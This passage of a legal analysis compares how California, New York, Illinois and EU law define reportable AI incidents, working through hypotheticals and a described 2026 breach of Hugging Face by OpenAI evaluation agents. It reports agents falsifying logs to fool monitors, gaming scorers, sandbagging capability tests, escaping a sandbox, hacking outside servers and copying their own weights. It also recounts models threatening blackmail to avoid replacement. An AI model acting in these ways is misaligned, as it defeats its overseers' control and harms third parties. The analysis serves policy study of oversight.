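It is also uncertain whose control matters. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to the control of the "developer or user", but the loss-of-control category doesn't specify whose control must be lost. Suppose a customer tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and has it disable a factory's alarms, and a worker is burned. The model did what its user wanted, but the developer's controls failed. If the developer's loss of control is enough, much ordinary misuse that ends in injury would become reportable, and "loss of control" would mean something quite different from the escape scenarios the committee discussed.

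### What "causing" requires

The definitions use three expressions for causation. Weight theft must "result in" death or injury, loss of control must be "causing" death or injury, and a catastrophic risk exists where the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The last is the easiest to satisfy, since a contribution can be material even if the harm would have happened anyway.

"Results in" may require more. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that similar words in a criminal drug statute require that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's act, at least where that act was not sufficient by itself to cause it. Courts need not interpret a civil reporting law the same way. California's civil courts generally ask whether something was a substantial factor in causing the harm, a test that usually gives the same result but is easier to satisfy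 when several causes combine.

The loss of control, not just the model, has to cause the injury. If an agent gave a patient a harmful dose before a nurse pressed a stop button that failed, the agent caused the injury but the button's failure did not. Causation is harder to establish when the chain of events is longer. An agent that has escaped control might take down an ambulance service's computers, forcing dispatchers to use pen and paper, and a man with a heart attack might wait eleven minutes longer and die. Doctors may never be able to tell whether he would have lived without the delay. Because the category covers only actual death or injury, the duty to report the escape would depend on a medical opinion about one patient.

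The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a large developer's right to argue that some other person or factor may be responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. This right concerns blame for the harm, so it should not excuse a developer from reporting an incident that otherwise fits the definition.

### Deception without assuming intent

In ordinary legal usage, a person deceives someone by making them believe something the deceiver knows is false, generally on purpose. There is no agreed method for establishing what a model knows or intends. If the deception category required a human-like mental state, a developer could always answer that its model had none, and no incident would qualify.

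The laws of California and New York define an AI model as a system that infers how to produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", so their legislatures were willing to attribute objectives to software without supposing that it has a mind. A court could therefore judge deception by function, asking whether the model produced a false or misleading signal and whether the signal's effect on the developer's oversight explains why the model produced it. Illinois takes its definition of artificial intelligence from another statute.

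That question separates deception from error. Language models often state falsehoods, and an agent may report that it ran a test when it did not. There is good reason to call such false reports a technique for subverting oversight if the agent makes them mainly when a truthful report would lead a monitor to stop it, but little reason if it makes them whether or not anyone checks. A developer can examine this by running the same task many times with the monitor on and off, and by reading the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they act. A line about avoiding the monitor is strong evidence of deception, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it, because the written reasoning may not reflect everything that shaped the output.

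The words "to subvert" could describe a purpose or a result. If they describe a result, a model would satisfy them even if its misleading output only happened to prevent the monitor from detecting its behaviour. The word "techniques" makes that reading less likely, since it suggests a method rather than an accident.

Deception is also narrower than interference. The coding agent from the earlier examples switched off its developer's logs for an hour. If it left a plain record of the command, it subverted monitoring but deceived nobody, and the category does not apply. If it had replaced the logs with invented entries, it would also have deceived the developer. The deception must be "against the frontier developer". A model that a bank runs on its own servers could give the bank's compliance software false information for months without meeting this condition.

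### The exception for evaluations

Developers and outside researchers test whether a model will deceive its overseers by creating situations in which it might. Unless the law exempts these tests, each one in which the model does deceive them could become a reportable incident, and a company that tested less would have less to report.

The exception covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" presumably means deceptive subversion of oversight. A test of programming skill has a different aim, so the exception does not apply if a model fakes its results during such a test to get past the monitoring software. The exception also does not seem to apply to a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities so that its developer will release it with fewer restrictions. In that case, the developer would still have to show that the capability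 test was part of its "controls or monitoring". The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity evaluation, raised the same issue on a large scale.

When a company asks testers to provoke any misconduct they can, deception is one of several behaviours the test is designed to elicit. Training is harder to classify. A developer that rewards a model for completing millions of tasks may discover that the model has learned to mislead the program that grades it. Training runs often include evaluations, but their main purpose is to change the model, so the exception probably does not protect the developer unless the particular task was a test for deception.

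It is also unclear how far the "context" of an evaluation extends. Suppose researchers give a model a fictional monitor to deceive, and it also deceives the real software that watches the test environment. The researchers designed the test to elicit deception, but they were relying on that software to work. A narrow reading of "context" would exclude only the staged deception from the definition of an incident. That reading would make more sense, because the failure of the real safeguard is not part of the experiment.

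The exception excludes much of the behaviour that made legislators worry about deceptive models. The Assembly committee's September analysis describes four episodes in which models showed some ability to evade oversight. GPT-4 told a gig worker that it was visually impaired so that the worker would help it pass a test meant to block bots. A model due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was to go. Models that were losing at chess hacked their opponent. In a staged scenario, Claude 4 learned of an engineer's affair and indicated that it would blackmail him to avoid being replaced. Probably none of these would be a critical safety incident under the deception category. GPT-4 misled a stranger rather than its developer, the chess models cheated another program, and the other two episodes took place in experiments designed to observe such conduct. Large developers may still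 have to disclose findings like these in summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but not as incidents.

### A falsified log

An incident falls into the deception category only if it meets every condition. Suppose a developer uses its own frontier model as an agent to maintain its training software. A monitoring program reads the agent's activity log and suspends the agent if it opens the store of passwords. One night the agent needs a password to finish a routine job. It opens the store, then rewrites the log entry to show a permitted file instead, so the monitor does not suspend it. Two days later an engineer compares the log with a separate record on the server and finds the change, but nobody has been hurt.

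The first condition is that the behaviour came from a frontier model. The agent qualifies if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. A small model that the company had trained separately for maintenance work would not qualify.

The agent must also have used deceptive techniques. A rewritten log entry looks like one, but the developer should rule out a fault in the logging software. If the developer repeats the job 200 times with the monitor on and 200 times with it off, and the agent falsifies the log 46 times with the monitor on and 3 times with it off, the difference is hard to explain as random error.

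The deception was against the developer because the developer ran both the agent and the monitor. If a customer had run them, this requirement would not be met.

The agent must also have acted to subvert controls or monitoring. The false entry kept the monitor from suspending the agent, so this condition is met. A false entry in a log that no person or program reads would be a weaker case.

The agent was doing ordinary work, so the evaluation exception does not apply. If the engineers had planted the password to test whether the agent would take it and hide the evidence, the exception would apply.

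The developer and the state are most likely to disagree about the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk. An engineer who looks only at that night might say that the password opened a database of test results, nothing in it could contribute to 50 deaths, and so there is nothing to report. A colleague might answer that the company's safety assessment assumed the monitor would catch an agent that exceeded its permissions, and the company now knows that the agent can get past it. The word "demonstrates" supports the colleague's reading. The test in SB 1047 was whether an event increased a risk, but under SB 53 it is enough that the manner of the deception reveals the increase.

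An example shows why "materially" remains difficult to apply. Suppose a company's assessment assumed that its monitor would miss 1 dangerous action in 100, but new tests show that it misses 40 in 100. If the company had put the yearly chance of a catastrophe by this route at 1 in 10 million, and everything else stays the same, the chance is now 1 in 250,000. The risk is forty times what the company had thought, but still very small. Whether the increase is material depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or an absolute difference, and the statute does not specify which. The statute also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk, so a developer could argue that a chance of 1 in 250,000 is not material to begin with, even though more than 50 lives would be at stake.

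The law does not set a baseline for the comparison either. The natural candidate is the company's latest written assessment, since large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. An episode in which the model defeats a safeguard the assessment relied on, or crosses one of the framework's thresholds, would then be good evidence of a material increase. This approach is workable, but oddly, a company that had candidly rated its monitor as poor would have less of an increase to report than one that had been overconfident. Small frontier developers need not have a framework, so they may have no assessment to use as a baseline.

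### The New York and Illinois texts

New York and Illinois both copied these provisions. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor and legislators had reached a stalemate before they agreed to rewrite the RAISE Act largely in California's language.

Gluck calls the New York and California definitions identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine writes more cautiously that Illinois "closely tracks" both. The wording supports Gluck. New York's Assembly Bill 9449, the companion of the amending bill that Hochul signed, has the same four categories as California's SB 53, the same three forms of conduct, and the same exclusions from catastrophic risk. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the version printed after amendment in the legislature, also has all of these. The differences are in numbering, punctuation, conjunctions, and the use of "50" or "fifty".

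Gluck's summary of the definition is less reliable than her conclusion about it. The summary includes "loss of property" in the loss-of-control category. The July draft of SB 53 included it there, but none of the enacted definitions does. The summary also attributes a requirement of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk to the RAISE Act, but that requirement comes from the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. A compliance officer who relied on the summary might report an agent that destroyed a customer's files even though no state required it.

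Identical definitions can still apply to different events, because the terms around them vary. New York's law applies only to models with a link to the state. Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains" a frontier model, while the other two states use "has trained". A company that trained a frontier model in 2025 and then stopped training models could argue that it is no longer a frontier developer in Illinois. The argument is weak, since the law plainly concerns models already in use. The courts of each state will also interpret the shared words for themselves, so "loss of control" could come to mean something different in each.

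### Who may refine the definition

California gave no agency an express power to revise the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, but the department can only make recommendations to the Legislature. The July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but the September amendments removed that power. The Office of Emergency Services designs the reporting mechanism, which must collect the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The office's instructions could influence how developers interpret the categories, but they would not change the law.

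New York went further by providing for regulations under its law. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from the bill's Senate sponsor, describes a new office with power to "issue rules and regulations". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the Department of Financial Services may adopt regulations to implement the law and may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. A regulation cannot contradict the statute, so the department could hardly remove the injury condition from the loss-of-control category. It could probably explain what loss of control means, or which tests fall within the evaluation exception. It might also create a separate duty to report weight thefts that injured nobody, without changing the definition.

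The reporting provisions of SB 315 give the Illinois emergency management agency a weaker role. The agency must produce an annual report, the first by 1 January 2029, in which it can recommend changes to the Act.

Federal law could also introduce a different definition. California and New York, like Illinois, let a developer follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's, once a state agency has designated those rules. Some of the 2026 federal bills drop the requirement of actual harm, so a developer that chose to follow the federal rules might have to report more than the state definition requires.

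Of these agencies, only New York's could have refined the definition by regulation before the end of 2026, and the state's law was not yet in force. The codified text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) was last revised on 3 April 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by that date, but they do not have to cover incidents.

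## Serious incident: the European definition by harm

The EU AI Act defines its reportable event by the harm that follows, whatever the model did to bring it about. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these results:

1. someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
2. critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
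3. someone infringes obligations in EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
4. property or the environment suffers serious harm.

One death is enough, and nobody has to judge whether a catastrophe has become more likely.

The wording of Article 3(49) resembles a definition that the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD calls an event an incident if it results in actual harm and a hazard if it is only potentially harmful. Article 3(49) covers only actual harm.

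### Two duties with one definition

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where it occurred. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the Act's equivalent of frontier models. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the European AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, Article 73 applies to the toolmaker and Article 55(1)(c) may apply to the model's developer.

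The definition fits the second duty awkwardly because Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, whereas a general-purpose model is a component used to build systems. In the draft, the European Commission acknowledges that the Act defines a serious incident only for systems, and refers model providers to the Code of Practice and separate guidelines.

Article 73 has large exceptions. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. According to the draft, this applies to AI that helps to run electricity, water or road networks, to much of the AI in banking, and to medical devices. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars, aircraft or ships at all. Makers of lifts, toys and machinery have no such exception and may have to report the same accident under two laws.

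These exceptions leave few incidents to report in the infrastructure category under Article 73, because the systems most likely to disrupt a power grid are covered by reporting duties in other laws. But the draft is inconsistent, because an earlier passage treats an irreversible disruption that a company has reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, as a serious incident under the AI Act too.

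A report under Article 73 also starts an investigation. The provider must assess the risk and correct the fault, but it must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates and changes to log files, so a provider must notify the authority before installing even an urgent fix for a dangerous fault.

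The two duties have different starting dates. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. A year later, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of these models, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

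Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement may not formally cover Article 73, which is in the Act's chapter on monitoring after sale rather than the chapter on high-risk requirements. In September 2026 the copy of *Article 73* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website still gave the original date. The uncertainty may matter little in practice, because no provider is clearly bound to report if the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. The first reports under Article 73 are therefore unlikely to be compulsory before December 2027.

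The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a consultation that ran until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by the end of November. Spain's AI supervisory agency has issued its own guide to reporting serious incidents, described in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. The Commission's guidance would not bind a court even in final form, but the draft is the fullest account of how the Commission reads Article 3(49). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the article's terms are undefined or vague and that industry has criticised them for it.

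### Incidents and malfunctions

The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The Commission's draft defines an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A system malfunctions if it does not work as intended, or falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission does not want a strict line between the two, and its examples of both are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

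Because the definition covers more than malfunctions, the authority could receive many reports that reflect an error rate it already knew about. Suppose a provider states that its image-reading tool misses 5 per cent of tumours. If hospitals use the tool on 2,000 scans that contain a tumour, the provider should expect about 100 misses. None is clearly a malfunction, because the tool performs as documented, but each is a misclassification, so any that leads to a death fits the definition.

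"Unexpected system behaviour" is broad enough to include nearly everything SB 1047 was meant to describe. An agent behaves unexpectedly if it sets up an account nobody asked for or switches off its developer's logs. Under the European definition, both are incidents, but neither is a serious incident unless it leads to one of the four harms.

### A doctor who follows bad advice

The draft uses a but-for test for causation. An incident causes a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without the incident. Under Article 73, the provider does not need proof of this, since a reasonable likelihood is enough. The cause can also be indirect, so a human decision may come between the system and the harm. In one of the draft's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis, and the wrong treatment harms the patient.

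The test can be hard to apply to a single patient. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 10 per cent of tumours of a certain kind, but miss 60 per cent when a tool has wrongly marked the scan as clear. Of every 60 tumours missed after the tool's error, radiologists alone would have found about 50. If one of those 60 patients dies of the tumour, the chance that the tool's error caused the miss is about five in six. If radiologists alone would have missed 40 per cent, the chance falls to one in three. The draft seems to equate "reasonably likely" with more probable than not, which would exclude the second case. A cautious provider might still consider a one-in-three chance of having contributed to a death to be a reasonable likelihood.

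The draft limits indirect causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A doctor who trusts the tool too readily makes a foreseeable mistake, so the provider remains responsible for reporting. Running a brain scan through software for dental X-rays is probably not foreseeable misuse, so the provider would have nothing to report.

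The doctor's case fits Article 3(49) well, but the provider may not have to report it under the AI Act. A tool that reads scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, and Article 73 requires reports about medical devices only for infringements of fundamental rights. The provider would report the death to the medical-device regulator under that sector's rules. If the doctor had consulted a general chatbot, the developer of the underlying model might have to report the death to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c).

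In a case like this, a definition by harm is clearer than one by behaviour, because the provider does not have to decide whether the tool acted "autonomously", whether a user "requested" the error or whether anyone lost control. The remaining question is whether the tool caused the harm, and medical regulators have long experience with questions of cause.

Causation is harder to establish when several systems are involved. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that each incident involves one system failing on one occasion. It gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, although no one had agreed to raise them.

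The but-for test works in some of these cases. If two systems interact and removing either would have prevented the harm, each is a cause, and both providers may have to report. The test works badly when a hundred systems each contribute a little and removing any one would have changed nothing. Each of the fuel algorithms may also have worked exactly as intended, so it is unclear whether any of them had an incident at all. The OECD's definition is better suited to harm involving several systems because it covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems", whereas Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system".

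### How serious and how lasting

In the draft, serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, a hospital stay, and a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant daily activities. The Commission took much of this list from guidance on medical devices. This definition is much more demanding than "bodily injury" in California's law.

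A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. The draft treats a disruption as serious if, for example, it could threaten lives or it destroys key infrastructure. It is irreversible if operators must rebuild physical plant, cannot reliably restore essential records they have lost, or have a substation out of service for years until a replacement arrives.

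If an AI system that balances the supply on a regional grid causes a three-day blackout for two million people, and engineers restore the power without replacing anything, the disruption is serious but not irreversible. The provider would have to report the blackout only for its other effects, such as the death of a patient whose ventilator stopped. A much smaller failure that burned out one irreplaceable transformer might meet both conditions. The irreversibility condition excludes many events that a government would want to know about quickly, although other laws will often require a report. Under the draft, a provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent should still submit an initial report.

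The threshold for property damage is oddly low. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The draft says that the cost of repair is not decisive but should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. By this test alone, a high-risk system that ruined a €300 rug would have caused a reportable incident. The draft also says that seriousness depends on the scale and monetary value of the harm, which should exclude such cases, but it gives no minimum figure. For environmental harm, it uses criteria from EU environmental law: the previous condition of the site, and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage.

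### A filter that rejects women

The European definition differs most from the American ones on fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment system screens CVs for 300 employers. It passes 300 of 1,000 qualified men but only 180 of 1,000 equally qualified women. The employers interview only those who pass, so the system indirectly leads to the women's exclusion. The draft gives nearly the same example. None of the US state laws would require a report, because nobody is injured and the system neither deceives its developer nor evades control.

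Unlike the rest of Article 3(49), the clause on rights does not contain the word "serious". Read literally, it would make a single unlawful rejection a serious incident. The European Commission reads the clause narrowly, so that only infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights "on a large scale" have to be reported. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that need no action.

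The argument is sensible, but the text only partly supports it. The OECD's definition of a serious incident refers to "a serious violation of human rights", while the Act's clause has no such qualifier, and a court could take the omission as deliberate. The draft is also inconsistent on this point, since its examples of indirect causation include a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks one person as unreliable, who is then refused a loan.

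Whether an infringement is "large scale" also depends on whether its effects are counted for each employer or across all 300. One employer may have turned away only four women. Adding up the effects across all customers would be reasonable, since the provider makes the report and the same fault affects every customer. If the infringement occurs in several member states, it may also count as a "widespread infringement", for which the Act sets a shorter deadline.

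Harm is a much less clear test here than in the doctor's case, because an infringement is a legal conclusion. A gap between 30 and 18 per cent is evidence of discrimination, but EU law sets no fixed ratio. If the filter relies on an apparently neutral criterion, such as unbroken employment, the employer may try to justify it as a necessary means to a legitimate aim. The provider often does not know what justification its customers would offer, and it would have to form a view years before any court did. It also has no single event to start from, because the harm accumulates with each rejected CV and becomes apparent only when someone compares the totals.

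### What the Code of Practice adds

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, which covers serious incidents involving general-purpose models, adds a category that Article 3(49) lacks. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists a "serious cybersecurity breach" among the reportable events, with cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights as examples. The Code's deadline for reporting such a breach falls between those for infrastructure failures and for deaths.

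Exfiltration means moving the weights out of secure storage. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers access or transfer "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", so a model copying its own weights to an outside server counts just as a thief taking them does. It is enough that the weights, or associated assets such as the code needed to run them, left secure storage because of something the model did, whether or not it meant to escape. The Code also lists AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

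The Code is stricter on weight theft than the American state laws, which require a report only if someone is hurt. But its authority is uncertain, because a code can set out how to comply with the Act but cannot enlarge the Act's definition. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident under Article 3(49) and need not be reported. The AI Office could answer that stolen weights will probably lead to one of the listed harms. That answer is weak until such a harm occurs, because the article's wording is "leads to", not "may lead to".

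The Code also describes loss of control more precisely than the American laws do, as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That covers the hospital agent that kept adjusting doses after a nurse pressed the stop button, but not the one that only set a pump wrongly. However, the Code lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess in advance, not as a category of reportable incident. A model that ignored every command for a week might therefore never be reported if it harmed no one and breached no system.

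According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, a report under the Code must give the timeline of the incident, the harm and those affected, the chain of events and the model's part in it. It must also include corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The Commission published a standard template for these reports in November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *L’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand*. The firm act legal explains that the template also covers data on near misses and that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. A provider may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. Act legal criticises the lack of a clear field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

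### An agent in someone else's server

Suppose a developer's agent, while looking for information to complete a task, guesses the password to a small German company's server. It reads some files and leaves. The server works as before and nobody is injured.

Most of Article 3(49) plainly does not apply. The company does not run critical infrastructure, and its server still works as intended, so the harm to property is probably not serious even if the company pays specialists to check it. It is less clear whether the clause on rights applies. If the files contained personal data, the agent's access may have infringed data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The infringement would probably be "large scale" if the files held a million patients' records, but hardly if they held ten customers' addresses. The developer's duty then depends on which files were on the server, even though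 the agent did the same thing in either case and the authority has the same reason to want to know about it.

The outcome is different under the Code, because an intrusion of this kind can count as a cyberattack. The developer must still decide whether the breach was "serious", a term the Code's glossary does not define on its own.

OpenAI's recent practice suggests that the definition matters in practice. Independent researchers reported that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May 2026 and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempts to exploit the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).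 Because OpenAI did report the graver breach of Hugging Face, Euractiv inferred that the company may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a second episode. According to four security researchers, 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, between 11 May and 2 July 2026, and used it to exchange results. Some agents also probed the site for security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) connects this episode with an incident report that the Commission confirmed on 7 September. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki episode. As quoted, the Commission's spokesperson confirmed "an incident report" without naming the incident, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Either way, it is hard to find any of the four harms in the edits themselves, which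 were a nuisance to the site's owners but are notable mainly for how the agents behaved.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies while a developer is still testing a model. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the regulators' powers extend in such cases. She cites Google's disclosure that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

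Four members of the European Parliament, including one of the Act's lead negotiators, say that its rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission's spokesman rejects this, saying that the Act is enforceable from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

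The text of the Act favours the lawmakers' argument if the model has never been released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. It does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test fits that description once the agent is inside someone else's server. But the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials, and an escape is an accident. The argument for exclusion is much weaker if the agent runs on a model that customers can already use.

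The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation. In October 2026, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face breach reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

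### Conduct that harms nobody

The table compares the definitions by applying them to events from this section and the previous one. The column for the Code assumes that the event involves a general-purpose model with systemic risk and that the model's provider has signed the Code.

| Event | Article 3(49) alone | Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies after a doctor follows a model's wrong advice | Yes | Yes | Not normally |
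| A hiring filter rejects women on a large scale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outsiders steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Probably not | Yes, if the breach is serious | No |
| A model copies its own weights to an outside server and nobody is hurt | Probably not | Yes, if the breach is serious | Only if it deceived the developer and the risk condition is met |
| An agent enters a third party's server and nobody is hurt | Only if it seriously affects rights or property | Probably, if the breach is serious | Only if it deceived the developer and the risk condition is met |
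| An agent falsifies its developer's log and nobody is hurt | No | Probably not | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The falsified log is the clearest example of a gap in the European rules. A lawyer could call the agent's conduct a cybersecurity breach because it opened a store of passwords without permission, but it did so inside its developer's own network and took nothing out. The Code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of systemic risk, and developers must consider such capabilities in the risk assessments they report to the AI Office. The Office might therefore learn of the episode from the developer's next assessment, but it would have no right to a prompt incident report.

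## A test of the definitions: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Writing for LawAI, a legal research group, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* as the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems that were not yet public. They conclude that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it. The agents harmed an outside company but injured nobody, and the definitions differ most on cases of this kind.

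### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and on a research model it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. From 8 July the agents found ways around that restriction. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, collected login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

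Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers (Fortune, 2026). A security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, which they connected with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers on 21 July.

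OpenAI also invited outside investigators to its offices. Wijk and Cotra, of the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked there for six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

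Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI says they went looking for the answers. The investigators think most agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so the two accounts overlap.

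The investigation had limits that affect the legal question. OpenAI set the scope, which covered events only up to 13 July and left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them. The investigators warn that the model's summaries may have been too charitable about deception.

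### The four categories applied

The table applies California's definition of a critical safety incident to these facts. The last four rows are the conditions of the deception category, and an event must meet all four.

| Category or condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury | Not met | Nobody was hurt, and the agents were after credentials, data and code rather than weights |
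| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Not met | The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Not met | OpenAI probably lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Arguable | Agents faked records and forged credentials, but one can call this cheating and hacking rather than deception |
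| Use of those techniques to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable | The faked records were meant for a check that OpenAI did not run; the forged credentials did defeat a real control |
| Not in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably met | The evaluation tested hacking, not deception |
| A manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | The event revealed dangerous abilities, but the deception itself is only part of that evidence |

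The facts support a finding of loss of control better than most of the hypothetical cases do. On 5 July, after an earlier intrusion, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It resumed the evaluation on 7 July with new restrictions, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Staff had tried to contain the agents and failed. OpenAI could answer that it was always able to end the evaluation, as it did on 20 July, but that ability was of little use while nobody knew there was a reason to use it. This dispute does not affect reporting under SB 53, because loss of control without an injury is not reportable.

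### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, no public source showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August reports established that many had, though rarely from people.

An ExploitGym agent proves that it has broken into its target by retrieving a hidden piece of data. The agents soon found a way to work out this data without breaking in. They believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they tried to falsify the record. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the fakes they found were small tests, and they found no agent that had managed to erase an earlier entry.

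The faked records subverted nothing, because the check they were meant to fool did not exist, so they could fall under the statute only if its words "to subvert" describe a purpose rather than a result. A scorer is also a doubtful example of "controls or monitoring", since it measures what an agent has achieved and does not restrain it. But a developer relies on such scores to know what its models can do, and an agent that can fake the record of its actions could mislead a security monitor in the same way.

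The two August reports seem to disagree about how far the falsification went. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors used records other than those transcripts.

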